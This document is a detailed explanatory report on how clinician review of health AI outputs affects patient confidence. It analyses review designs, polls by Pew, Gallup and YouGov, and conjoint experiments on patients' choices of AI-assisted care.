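# Clinician review of health AI and patient confidence: what the evidence shows, by use

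## What clinician review of AI is and how patient confidence is measured

Clinician review of health AI means that a licensed health professional checks an AI system's output and can accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. The output might be a mark on a mammogram, a suggested diagnosis, a prescription renewal or a recommendation on an insurance claim. Hospitals, software makers and insurers promise patients this kind of check. Insurers promise it as part of utilization review, in which they decide whether care is medically necessary and covered.

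Clinician review of an AI output may catch mistakes, and it may also make patients more comfortable with the output. But a reviewer can reassure patients even while approving everything. Patients who don't know about the review won't be reassured by it, however many errors it catches. Showing that review reassures patients therefore takes different evidence from showing that the reassurance is justified.

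### One flagged scan, several kinds of review

When an AI system marks a small area of a screening mammogram as suspicious, "a clinician reviews it" can describe quite different procedures.

The most familiar form of clinician review is final sign-off. A radiologist looks at the marked image, edits the finding if necessary and approves the result, which then enters the patient's official record. *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes this as the usual form of human involvement once a system is in use. But a signature doesn't show whether the radiologist read the image carefully or only glanced at it. Hospital logs don't show this either. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reviewer who rarely edits may have an accurate system or may not be looking hard enough. *Institutionalised distrust and human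 oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) discusses the same worry in European law, where critics fear "rubber stamping" and data protection authorities have demanded more than "a token gesture".

A hospital may instead give its staff the power to override the AI, so that its result stands unless somebody steps in. In the mammogram example, the patient would be recalled for further tests by default. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study of prostate MRI under European Union rules, describes a semi-autonomous system that sends uncertain scans for manual reading. Its users must also be able to overrule it and pass a case to a radiologist, for instance when the image is poor. The power to override is weaker than a duty to check, so an arrangement in which nobody has to check the output before it takes effect is not clinician review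 as defined above.

In a third arrangement, the radiologist makes the decision and the AI only advises. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* distinguishes a "second-reader" set-up (sequential review), in which the radiologist reads the images without AI and then again with the AI's analysis, from a "concurrent-reader" set-up (concurrent review), in which both are on the screen from the start. Sequential review lets the radiologist form an opinion before seeing the AI's analysis, whereas in concurrent review she may never form one independently. Breast screening programmes that normally use two radiologists can also replace one of them with AI and have a second specialist settle the cases where the AI and the remaining radiologist disagree. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, found this to be the most common design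 among the studies it covered.

Finally, in spot checks, the system acts and staff later examine a sample of cases or the ones it marked as uncertain. Poursoltan and colleagues call this "human-on-the-loop", as opposed to "human-in-the-loop", where a person must act before the output has any effect. That person need not be a clinician, so "human-in-the-loop" is broader than clinician review. Laux similarly distinguishes overseers who can shape the original decision from those who can only correct it afterwards. An audit may find a mistake after the patient has had an unnecessary biopsy, or after her cancer has had another year to grow.

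If the scan in this example had not been flagged, it might not have been read by a human at all. The breast screening review describes designs in which the AI clears very low-risk examinations by itself, removing between 20% and 70% of examinations from radiologists' lists. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* describes ongoing research into the same idea for chest X-rays. AI alone, meaning that an output takes effect with no human check, is therefore a real alternative to clinician review as well as a laboratory comparison, and one clinic can use both.

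### Three measurements

To say that review "restores" confidence is to say that confidence was at some level, fell when AI came in, and returned. Showing this takes three measurements of the same thing on the same scale: confidence in AI alone, confidence in AI with clinician review, and confidence in an unaided clinician, who decides without AI. The result can then be put as a fraction:

share of the gap closed = (reviewed AI − AI alone) / (unaided clinician − AI alone)

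The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Invented case | AI alone | Reviewed AI | Unaided clinician | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half restored | 40 | 55 | 70 | 15/30 = 50% |
| Fully restored | 40 | 55 | 55 | 15/15 = 100% |
| Small gap | 64 | 67 | 70 | 3/6 = 50% |
| No unaided clinician measured | 40 | 55 | unknown | cannot be calculated |

Clinician review raises patient confidence by 15 points in three of the four cases. In one, this restores half of the confidence lost when AI is used, and in another it restores all of it. In the third, the amount restored is unknown, because a study that doesn't measure confidence in a clinician working without AI can't show whether a rise of any size makes up for the loss.

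Sampling error makes the fraction very imprecise when the gap is small. Suppose three separate groups of respondents supply the scores, each with a margin of error of 3 points either way. The fraction is then about 50% give or take 12 percentage points in the half-restored case, but 50% give or take roughly 60 in the small-gap case, a range that includes both no restoration and complete restoration. The fraction can also fall below zero if review makes people more uneasy, or rise above 100% if they prefer a clinician with AI to a clinician without it. Full restoration only returns confidence to the level patients had in the unaided clinician, which may have been low.

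### How the experiments work

Two kinds of survey experiment supply most of these measurements. In a vignette experiment, participants read a short description of a situation and rate it. The researchers vary the description at random, so they can attribute differences between the groups' average ratings to the wording. Soellner and Koenigstorfer (2021), in *Compliance with medical recommendations depending on the use of artificial intelligence*, asked 452 people in the United States to imagine that a mole on their skin had changed. Participants read that a physician, a physician using AI, or an automated AI tool alone had assessed it. Half were told they had an early, mild skin cancer and half a more severe one. The recommended treatment was the same for everyone, and participants rated how likely they were to follow it. This design contains all three measurements, and in 2021 the two researchers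 knew of no earlier study that had compared all three.

In a conjoint experiment, participants see two options side by side, each with several features that vary at random, and pick one. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash and to choose between two clinic visits, six times. One visit might offer an AI that outperformed specialists, with a clinician present but no approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator. The other might offer an FDA-approved AI that performed as well as a general practitioner, with no clinician present. Because the features vary at random, researchers can use the choices across all 36,000 visits to isolate the effect of one feature. They calculate its average marginal component effect (AMCE), which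 is the average change in the probability that people choose an option when that feature changes. The AMCE for the presence of a clinician was 18.4 percentage points.

Participants saw only the words "clinician present during the visit". The researchers used this as a stand-in for oversight but did not tell participants that the clinician would check the diagnosis. Every visit in the experiment also used AI, so there was no unaided clinician to compare with, and the share of the gap closed by the 18.4-point rise is unknown.

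Both methods record what people say about imaginary situations. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) tested how reliable such answers are by comparing survey choices about immigrants with real choices from a natural experiment. The paired conjoint design did best, with estimates within 2 percentage points of the real effects on average. This is encouraging, but the subject was far from medicine. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* notes that, in theory, stated intentions should predict behaviour less well when the personal risk is high or people have little control over the outcome, both of which are often true of serious illness.

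### Confidence in what

A woman whose mammogram is flagged by AI could trust the mark on the image, the radiologist who looked at it, or the hospital that bought the software and decides how closely to supervise it. Surveys often use the single word "trust" for all three, although they can change separately and even in opposite directions. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025) found that participants rated physicians described as using AI as less trustworthy, even if the AI was used only for administration. A clinician's involvement could therefore raise trust in an AI output while the AI lowers trust in the clinician, and a study that measured only one of these effects would miss the other.

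Trust in a health system is also partly separate from trust in its use of AI. *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) measured both in a national survey of American adults. People with high general trust in the health care system were much more likely to trust it to use AI responsibly, but the correlation between the two was only 0.32. A statistical test of the survey items also found no evidence that the AI questions and the general questions measured the same attitude. A hospital therefore cannot assume that patients who trust it in general will also trust its use of AI.

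Trusting advice is also different from following it. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a survey experiment, presented health advice as coming from a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. Participants judged whether the advice was credible and, separately, whether the person in the story should take it. The named source affected credibility about three times as much as it affected judgments about taking the advice. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) also measured behaviour. Participants said they were less willing to follow advice if its label mentioned AI, with or without a physician's revision. They could then save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. About 19% did so when the label named only a physician, 19% when it named AI and 23% when it named both, differences small enough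 to be chance. The clicks alone would have shown no aversion to AI, though saving a link is a much smaller commitment than following medical advice.

### When trust is warranted

All of these measures describe the patient, not the reviewer or the software. Trust is warranted when it matches how reliable the reviewed system is, meaning the AI and the clinician together. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) use a stricter definition based on cause, in which trust in an AI model is warranted only if a change in the model's actual trustworthiness could change the trust. Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a program because its interface looks polished. That user's trust would stay the same if the predictions got worse and the interface didn't change.

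The definition suggests testing trust by measuring it, making the system better or worse, and measuring it again. The equivalent for clinician review would be to vary how many errors the reviewer catches and see whether patients' confidence changes accordingly. It probably would not, since patients almost never learn the catch rate. They rely on the clinician as a proxy, which Jacovi and colleagues accept as a legitimate route to trust in AI if the expert's judgment is itself trustworthy. That condition may not hold, because clinicians are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when their own judgment or other evidence should have led them to a different conclusion. Laux cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more when told that a human was in the loop, and warns that such trust is misplaced if the oversight does not work. Review that closed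 the whole confidence gap but caught no errors would be worse than review that reassured nobody, because patients would have lost their reason to ask for a second opinion.

### Where American patients start

Americans have a good deal of unease about health AI for clinician review to address, and probably more than they had two years ago. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) commissioned a poll of 1,007 adults in January 2026 and found 42% open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% of 1,006 people in its 2024 poll. The newer poll has a margin of error of 3.5 points, and the margin for the difference between the two polls is about 5, so a 10-point fall is unlikely to be noise. Ravi Tripathi, the centre's chief health informatics officer, attributes the fall to the normal hype cycle of a new technology and expects openness to recover within two to five years, but the published results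 include no test of this.

Nong and Platt's survey is older, from June and July 2023, but its questions were more specific. They asked 2,039 adults how true it was that their health care system would use AI responsibly, and that it would make sure an AI tool did not harm them. Answers were on a four-point scale, with the bottom two counted as low trust. On this measure, 65.8% had low trust that their system would use AI responsibly, and 57.7% had low trust that it would protect them from harm. People who had experienced discrimination while seeking care were less trusting on both questions. Knowing more about AI made no detectable difference, which suggests that informing patients about AI may not be enough to raise their trust. The same respondents averaged only 5.4 out of 12 for trust in the health care system generally, so some of the low trust they reported about AI probably existed before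 AI was introduced.

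## What opinion polls show, task by task

Nong and Platt asked Americans about their health system's use of AI without saying who, if anyone, would check it. In two large 2026 polls that did specify whether a person would check it, very few adults said they would accept AI making medical decisions alone, but about half would accept it if a person could review or overrule the result. The share who accept AI depends on the task and on how the pollsters worded the question.

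### Eight tasks in the Pew survey

The most detailed figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), based on a survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. For each of eight tasks, respondents could say they were open to AI doing it on its own, open to it if a human did a final review, or not open to it at all. The last column below, calculated from Pew's figures, shows the share of people who would accept AI with review among those who did not choose AI alone.

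| Task | Open to AI alone | Open with a human's final review | Not open | Accept with review, of those who did not choose AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating for a patient | 26% | 52% | 12% | 70% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 29% | 44% | 18% | 62% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 17% | 53% | 21% | 64% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 13% | 56% | 23% | 64% |
| Analyzing medical scans | 6% | 60% | 26% | 64% |
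| Explaining lab results | 8% | 53% | 31% | 58% |
| Making a diagnosis | 3% | 47% | 41% | 48% |
| Deciding an insurance claim | 5% | 38% | 46% | 40% |

The extra column excludes adults who would already let AI do the task by itself and shows what share of the rest would accept it with clinician review. The review column is similar for translation (52%) and lab results (53%), but 26% of adults would already let AI translate by itself. That leaves 74% who could be persuaded by review for translation, compared with 92% for lab results. Among those adults, 70% would accept AI with review for translation and 58% for lab results.

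The percentages for Pew's three answers add up to between 89% and 92% for each task, and the column counts the remaining respondents as not persuaded by review. Excluding them raises every figure, including diagnosis to 53% and insurance claims to 45%, but the three lowest tasks stay in the same order.

For each of four tasks (scheduling, refills, note-taking and scans), between 62% and 64% of people would accept AI only if a clinician reviewed its work. The similarity is surprising, because a misread scan might kill a patient, while a scheduling error might waste an afternoon. But more people would accept AI without any review for scheduling (29%) than for scans (6%).

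Review persuades the fewest people when AI decides an insurance claim. In the last column, diagnosis is 8 points above insurance and 16 points below scans. Fewer people would let AI make a diagnosis alone (3%) than would let it decide a claim alone (5%). Even with a human check, 41% reject AI diagnosis, almost as many as the 46% who reject AI claim decisions.

Some differences between groups are as large as the differences between tasks. Pew found that 86% of upper-income adults were open to AI ordering prescription refills, either alone or with review, compared with 59% of lower-income adults. For insurance claims, 65% of Asian adults were open to AI having some role, compared with 45% of Hispanic, 40% of White and 39% of Black adults. These figures combine people who want review with people who would accept AI without it, so they can't show which groups a promise of review would persuade.

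Sampling error is too small to explain the main contrasts. Pasquini (2026), in *Methodology*, gives a margin of error of plus or minus 1.8 percentage points for the full sample. A bigger concern is that people who take part may differ from those who don't. Of the panel members Pew invited, 86% responded, but the response rate falls to 3% once it includes people who never joined the panel or later left it. Nearly all of the interviews (3,362 of 3,488) took place online. Weighting can correct for the age or race of the people who are missing, but not fully for a distrust of technology that also keeps them from answering online surveys.

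### A doctor who can override

Gallup asked about a doctor's power to override the AI, whereas Pew had asked about a final review. The West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America polled 5,330 adults, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that 9% accepted AI making medical decisions without a doctor's review, while 56% were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions that their doctor could change or override. For two specific tasks, Gallup also asked about doctors making the decision with some help from AI.

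| Share comfortable | No doctor involved | AI decides, doctor can override | Doctor decides with some AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing medical images | 13% | 53% | 52% |
| Making medication decisions | 11% | 49% | 45% |

The last two columns describe very different divisions of labour, yet respondents were about equally comfortable with both for images and slightly more comfortable with the override for medication. Patients are unlikely to prefer that an AI decide instead of a doctor. They probably respond to any assurance that a doctor has authority over the outcome, without thinking much about the procedure, though the poll did not test this explanation.

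A clinician's power to override an AI's decisions carries no duty to check them, so a hospital could offer the arrangement that 56% of Gallup's respondents found comfortable without any clinician review. The distinction between being able to override and actually reviewing is easily lost in retelling. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) describes the condition as a clinician being able to "review and override" the AI's decisions, which sounds closer to a routine check than Gallup's "change or override" does.

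Gallup's results cast some doubt on Pew's ranking of tasks. In Pew's survey, 66% were open to AI analyzing scans in some form, and only 50% to AI making a diagnosis. In Gallup's, comfort with AI reviewing images when a doctor could override it (53%) was no higher than comfort with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions in general (56%). This may be because Pew asked about "analyzing" scans, which leaves somebody else to decide what the analysis means for the patient, while Gallup's questions about images also mentioned decisions, at least where the doctor made them with AI's help. Pew's large gap between scans and diagnosis may therefore depend partly on whether people imagine the AI producing information or reaching a verdict, although an AI that marks a mammogram as suspicious does some of both.

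Polls on prescriptions show a similar contrast. Pew found that 70% of respondents were open to AI ordering refills, with or without review, but a refill repeats a choice a doctor has already made. When Gallup asked about AI making medication decisions from a patient's medical history, only 49% were comfortable with it, even with an override. A company that uses AI to renew prescriptions shouldn't cite the refill figure as evidence of support for AI that chooses the drug.

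Neither poll's published results include a doctor working without AI, so they can't show whether clinician review fully restores confidence. The closest case in Gallup's poll is a doctor who uses AI, and only about half of respondents were comfortable with that.

Clinicians seem to underestimate their patients' comfort. Gallup separately surveyed 1,007 clinicians, and 36% of them thought that most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could override. Thompson describes the difference between this and the patients' 56% as a 20-point gap, but the 56% is a share of patients, while the 36% is a share of clinicians who gave a particular answer about patients. If every clinician had known the result of the patient survey, 100% of them would have said that most patients were comfortable, because 56% is a majority. It is more accurate to say that 64% of clinicians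 did not give the answer that matches the patient survey.

In the past year, 89% of the clinicians surveyed had used AI for work, but only 20% had received any formal training on it. This bears on whether patients' comfort is deserved, because patients who are reassured by a doctor's power to overrule AI are probably picturing a doctor who knows how the system tends to fail.

### Why 60% are still uncomfortable

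In the survey behind the task table, Pew found that 60% of adults were uncomfortable with AI in their own healthcare for things like diagnosis and treatment, 30% were comfortable and 10% were unsure. But 50% were open to AI making a diagnosis, nearly all of them only if a human reviewed it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% of adults were open to AI making a diagnosis but did not say they were comfortable with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment.

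Several differences between the questions could explain this. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) describes the comfort question as how people would feel "if their doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments". This mentions a doctor but doesn't say that the doctor will check the AI's output. The question also covers treatment, which the task list left out, and is about the respondent's own care, whereas the task list is about AI doing a job. Comfort is also a higher bar than openness, since people can be open to the use of AI and still feel uneasy about it.

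A general question about comfort may also capture worries that reviewing an AI's output cannot resolve. When Pew asked how AI would affect healthcare, 51% expected it to make the security of patients' health information worse, and 47% expected it to make the patient-doctor relationship worse. Only 24% thought it would make diagnoses less accurate, while 29% thought it would make them more accurate. A radiologist who checks an AI's reading of a scan can catch a missed tumour, but that does not prevent a data breach. Much of the discomfort Pew measured may therefore remain even if clinicians review AI outputs carefully.

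Gallup's question is closer to Pew's in wording. It also asked about comfort with AI in both diagnosis and treatment, but the result was 56%, almost twice Pew's 30%. In Gallup's question the AI made the decision, whereas in Pew's the doctor only used it, so one would expect Gallup's figure to be lower. But Gallup also told people their doctor could overrule the AI. This suggests that an explicit promise of control matters a great deal. It doesn't show that the promise raised comfort by 26 points, because the two organisations surveyed different people at different times. If Gallup's respondents considered AI with no doctor alongside AI with an override, the contrast might also have made the second option look better than it would have alone.

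Other research supports Pew's lower figure for questions that don't mention clinician review. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 1 in 4 Americans are comfortable with their doctor using AI.

Small changes in wording also make trends hard to read. IT-Online's *Americans uncomfortable with AI in healthcare* (2023) describes an earlier Pew survey of 11,004 adults, in which 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their provider "relied on" AI to do things like diagnose disease and recommend treatments, and 39% said they would be comfortable. In 2026 the uncomfortable share was the same, the comfortable share was apparently 9 points lower, and 10% said they were unsure. The earlier answers add up to 99%, which leaves no room for a similar unsure group, so people who once felt they had to choose a side may have taken the new option. The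 verb may also have changed, and "relied on" suggests less checking by the doctor than "using" does. The word is "using" in Pew's 2026 charts but "relied on" in a local news report, *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026).

Between 2022 and 2026, adults under 30 became more pessimistic about AI's effect on patients' health outcomes, while adults over 65 became more optimistic and opinion overall barely changed. In 2022, 44% of adults under 30 thought AI would improve outcomes and 29% thought it would worsen them. By 2026, 31% expected improvement and 45% expected worse outcomes. Adults under 30 were also the least comfortable age group in 2026, with 68% uncomfortable with their doctor using AI. These results are evidence against the idea that unease about health AI is mostly unfamiliarity and will fade as people who grew up with the technology become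 a larger share of patients.

People's own use of AI is hard to reconcile with their poll answers about AI acting alone. Only 8% of Pew's respondents were open to AI explaining lab results without human review. Yet in the January 2026 poll from Ohio State Wexner Medical Center, 44% said they used AI to help explain test results or a diagnosis, and 62% said they used it to understand symptoms before deciding whether to seek care. No clinician checks those answers before the person reads them. The results probably differ because people choose to consult a chatbot and can ignore its answers, whereas a clinic that hands the job to AI makes that choice for them. If so, many people who say they reject AI acting alone may object more to being unable to refuse its output than to the lack of review. Clinician review would address that objection only indirectly, since it lets the clinician, rather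 than the patient, reject the output.

### Insurance, and who "a human" is

Pew asked about final review by "a human" rather than a clinician, a difference that news coverage has blurred. CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* reports that more than half of respondents were open to AI analyzing scans and lab results "provided a healthcare professional supervised the process". The article also gives 41% as the share who don't want AI making a diagnosis on its own, but in Pew's results that is the share who don't want it even with human review. Another 47% would accept AI diagnosis only with review, so 88% rejected it without review.

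For a scan, the difference between human review and clinician review may not matter much, because most people would probably picture a radiologist. For an insurance claim, the reviewer could be a claims analyst with no medical training, a nurse, or a doctor paid by the insurer. Pew's 38% combines people who may have pictured any of these, so it doesn't measure how many would accept AI claim decisions if they knew that an independent physician checked each one. The figure might be higher in that case, or lower if respondents who had imagined a doctor learned that the reviewer was a clerk.

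Other polls on insurance don't fill this gap. In March 2025, YouGov asked 1,181 American adults with health insurance whether they trusted AI with several parts of the insurance process, but none of the items included human review.

| Insurance task | Trust AI | Distrust AI |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying preventive care or wellness programs | 43% | 41% |
| Suggesting a health plan | 41% | 44% |
| Detecting fraud | 41% | 42% |
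| Answering customers' questions | 38% | 47% |
| Submitting claims | 35% | 50% |
| Evaluating and approving claims | 30% | 55% |

YouGov concludes that people trust AI more to make suggestions than to approve claims. Its figures support this, with trust 11 points higher for suggesting a plan than for approving a claim. But trust was as high for detecting fraud as for suggesting a plan, and fraud detection is hardly a suggestion made for the customer's benefit, so the difference between advising and deciding probably isn't the whole explanation. YouGov also writes that most people want a human in the loop for claims. That is a reasonable guess given 55% distrust, but YouGov did not ask about it, and a human reviewer might not reassure some of those who distrust AI. In Pew's survey, 46% rejected AI claim decisions with or without a human reviewer.

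30% of people told YouGov they trusted AI to evaluate and approve claims, but 15 months later only 5% told Pew they were open to AI deciding claims on its own. Attitudes are unlikely to have fallen that far in that time. YouGov did not say that the AI would act alone, so some people may have assumed that a person would be involved. YouGov also asked only about evaluating and approving claims, while Pew asked about deciding them, which includes denying them.

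An even more favourable figure comes from a survey of 600 insured adults that the software vendor Zyter|TruCare commissioned from the polling firm Pollfish. According to TechTarget's *7 in 10 patients concerned AI will drive unfair claims denials*, 65% said they liked their health plan using AI for tasks such as claims processing and prior authorization, the insurer's check before care is given. In the same survey, 67% feared that AI could unfairly deny them care. If everyone answered both questions, at least 32% gave both answers. The two can be consistent, since a patient might welcome AI that approves a scan in minutes and fear AI that refuses one just as quickly. But a vendor could truthfully advertise the 65% and leave out the 67%, which is a good reason to name the sponsor whenever the figure is used.

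In the Zyter|TruCare survey, half of respondents said they trusted a human claims analyst more than AI. That share is low for a human reviewer, which suggests that people put less trust in a promise of "human review" in insurance than in radiology. Because the question was about an analyst, this survey also leaves open what a clinician's involvement would add.

Some evidence suggests that people raise the clinician's role without prompting. In CHCF (2025), a report from the California Health Care Foundation, respondents discussed scenarios that included prior authorization and AI-powered screening. Most wanted to know how the application worked and how the doctor was involved, and many suspected that it might leave patients "screwed by the system". Interviewers had to explain most of the scenarios in detail before the majority understood them. Respondents to a national poll get one line on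 each task and no explanation, so some who answer about insurance claims probably have only a vague idea of what the AI would do.

### Review that patients don't know about

Respondents who chose "with a human's final review" in Pew's survey knew about the review because Pew had just described it to them. Patients usually get no such description. In Pew Research Center's August 2026 findings on disclosure, 16% of adults said a healthcare provider had ever used AI in their care, 37% said none had, and 46% were not sure. Among the 16%, 22% felt they understood very or extremely well how the provider had used it. So between 3% and 4% of all adults both know that AI was used in their care and feel they understand well how it was used.

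Doctors almost certainly use AI more often than patients realise. AARP's *artificial intelligence usage by health care providers* cites a 2026 American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians said they used AI in their work. Much of that use is summarising research or writing up notes, so the figure doesn't measure how many patients have had an AI-assisted diagnosis. But in Gallup's survey, 53% of primary care doctors had used AI to review patients' test results or imaging, the kind of use patients most want to hear about. People do seem to know that AI is used in healthcare, but they don't connect it with their own appointments. Sacred Heart University's *SHU 2025 Health Care AI Poll* (2025) found that 64.5% believed AI was already being used to deliver healthcare services.

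Pew found that 72% of adults thought it extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI in their care. The share who wanted to be told was 81% for analyzing scans and for making a diagnosis, 80% for explaining lab results, 72% for note-taking, 64% for refills and 56% for scheduling. Pew's list did not include insurance claims, but two-thirds of respondents in the Zyter|TruCare survey wanted their insurer to notify them in plain language when it used AI, and 6% said they didn't need to know.

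Many patients also want influence over the use of AI in their care, as well as information about it. In Pew's findings, 63% wanted more say over whether a provider uses AI in their care, while 21% were comfortable with the say they had. Clinician review gives control over the AI to the clinician, so telling a patient that a radiologist will sign the AI reading of her scan does not help her decline it.

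Review can therefore reassure patients only if they are told about it, but telling them may not leave them more confident than they were before. A woman who doesn't know that AI read her mammogram has lost no confidence because of it. If the hospital then tells her that an AI read the scan and a radiologist checked it, the news about the AI may worry her as much as the radiologist's check reassures her. Pew's and Gallup's respondents compared reviewed AI with AI alone, but she would be comparing it with a radiologist reading the scan without AI, which is what she thought had happened.

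## Experiments comparing reviewed AI with AI alone

In five studies across four countries, people chose medical AI more often, and usually trusted it more, when researchers randomly added a clinician to its description. The studies differ on whether people care more about the clinician or the AI's accuracy, and much of that difference comes from how the researchers designed the surveys and reported the results.

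Participants in all five studies knew that AI was part of the care, and none of the studies included a clinician working without AI. It is therefore unknown how much of the gap in patient confidence between AI alone and an unaided clinician is closed by clinician review.

### A clinician at the visit

Bracic and colleagues ran the rash experiment in December 2024 with 3,000 participants, who read that the rash could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In the scenario, a medical professional at the clinic sends them to a booth that photographs the rash, and an AI model makes an initial diagnosis from the picture. Participants chose among visits that all cost the same but varied at random in six features. The table gives the average effect (AMCE) of each feature on their choices.

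| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 (31.0 to 33.9) |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 (23.4 to 26.2) |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 (17.7 to 20.5) |
| Clinician present | No clinician present | 18.4 (17.3 to 19.5) |
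| AI trained on data representative of the US population | No information about the data | 11.9 (10.6 to 13.1) |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | 11.1 (10.1 to 12.1) |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a prominent American hospital | No such certification | 11.1 (10.1 to 12.1) |
| Certification by the local hospital | No such certification | 7.8 (6.8 to 8.8) |

Participants neither favoured nor avoided an AI trained mostly on data from white, male and wealthy people, compared with one whose training data they knew nothing about.

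The 18.4-point advantage for visits with a clinician is an average over all pairs, including those in which both visits had a clinician or neither did. Overall, participants chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without. In roughly half of the pairs, the two visits matched in this respect, so it couldn't affect the choice. In the other half, participants must have picked the visit with a clinician about 68% of the time. The rest of the time they chose the visit without one, presumably because it often had a better AI or more approvals.

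Participants also rated how much they would trust each diagnosis, from 1 to 5. Bracic and colleagues report that trust followed nearly the same pattern as choice. According to Wighton (2026), in *Medical AI*, trust was 0.68 points higher for an AI that performed better than a specialist than for one that performed worse than a general practitioner. If the effects on trust were exactly proportional to the effects on choice, a clinician's presence would have added about 0.4 points. The true figure may be lower, because having an AI as good as a general practitioner raised trust more than a clinician's presence did, while the two affected choice about equally. Some participants probably wanted a clinician at the visit for reasons other than a more trustworthy diagnosis.

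Participants' explanations of their first choice fit these results. In those explanations, 25.7% mentioned the AI's performance and 22.7% mentioned the clinician. Far fewer mentioned any other reason.

### How much accuracy people would give up

The table allows a rough comparison between the effects of AI accuracy and a clinician's presence. Raising the AI's accuracy from a general practitioner's level to better than a specialist's adds 13.4 points (32.5 minus 19.1), less than the 18.4 points for a clinician's presence. If the visits were otherwise alike, participants would therefore favour a GP-level AI with a clinician over a better-than-specialist AI without one by about 55% to 45%. The intervals around these figures are narrow enough that the 5-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

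An AI that is worse than a general practitioner gains 18.4 points when a clinician is added, nearly as much as the 19.1 points gained by replacing it with an AI that is as good as a general practitioner. The difference is 0.7 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 2.5, so participants would split about evenly between the worse AI with a clinician and the better AI alone.

Both comparisons assume that the effects add up, which can't be exactly right. The best AI with a clinician scores 50.9 points more than the worst AI without one. Adding those points to the 50% expected from two identical visits would give a 101% chance that participants choose the better visit. Some of the effects must therefore shrink when they occur together. A clinician might matter most when the AI is poor and hardly at all when it outperforms specialists, or people might want a clinician whatever the AI's record. Bracic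 and colleagues caution that their averages don't show the effects of particular combinations. The averages also combine all participants, so the 18.4 points could come from everyone having a mild preference for a clinician or from a minority who insist on one.

Whether it makes sense to accept a less accurate AI in exchange for clinician review depends on what the clinician does. Participants knew how accurate the AI was alone, but not how accurate it would be with a clinician. Someone who expected the clinician to catch the AI's mistakes may have been trying to get the most accurate diagnosis overall. If the clinician approved everything, that person would have given up the more accurate AI and gained nothing. Bracic and colleagues doubt that clinicians can oversee medical AI effectively, and co-author Nicholson Price told Wighton that there are limits to what clinicians can do.

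The 18.4 points could overstate the value of review, since the visits mentioned only a clinician's presence. A clinician in the room can feel the rash, answer questions and prescribe a cream, which patients might want even if nobody checked the AI. But the 18.4 points could also understate it, because the visits without a clinician were not clearly AI alone. Participants had read that a medical professional sent them to the booth and that the AI's diagnosis was only "initial", so some may have assumed that somebody would confirm it later.

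The prices were also equal, so participants could have a clinician without paying more, and the descriptions did not mention a longer wait. Bracic and colleagues point out that a strong preference for a clinician limits how far AI can extend care to places that have few of them. There, the alternative to AI alone may be a three-month wait or no care, and the experiment did not test how many people would still insist on a clinician under those conditions.

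Official approval might replace part of what a clinician adds. If their effects don't overlap, FDA approval and certification by the local hospital together add 18.9 points, about as much as a clinician's presence. A hospital can certify an AI once and use it for thousands of patients, whereas a clinician has to attend every visit.

### A provider's check on a smartwatch label

Patients respond to an explicit promise of review about as strongly as Bracic's participants responded to a clinician's presence. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 American patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch and phone app that detects possible atrial fibrillation, an irregular and often very rapid heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. Some labels said the patient's own healthcare provider had verified the AI's results,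 while others left this out. The labels also varied in seven other ways. Participants compared 16 pairs of labels and said which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use.

The abstract reports increases in trust of 14.1 to 19.3 points for four kinds of information together. The separate figures follow, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Information on the label | Change in probability of being trusted more | Change in probability of being preferred for use |
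|---|---|---|
| Approval by a regulator | 19.3 (16.0 to 22.7) | 13.3 (10.0 to 16.6) |
| High accuracy instead of low | 16.6 (14.4 to 18.9) | 14.9 (12.7 to 17.1) |
| Verification by the patient's provider | 15.5 (12.6 to 18.4) | 17.9 (15.0 to 20.8) |
| The AI's benefit over usual care | 14.1 (12.2 to 16.0) | 15.6 (13.3 to 17.9) |

Verification by a provider ranks third for trust and first for use. The intervals overlap, so the exact order could be due to chance, but the pattern resembles that in the rash experiment. In both, a clinician's involvement mattered more relative to accuracy when people chose what to use than when they judged what to trust.

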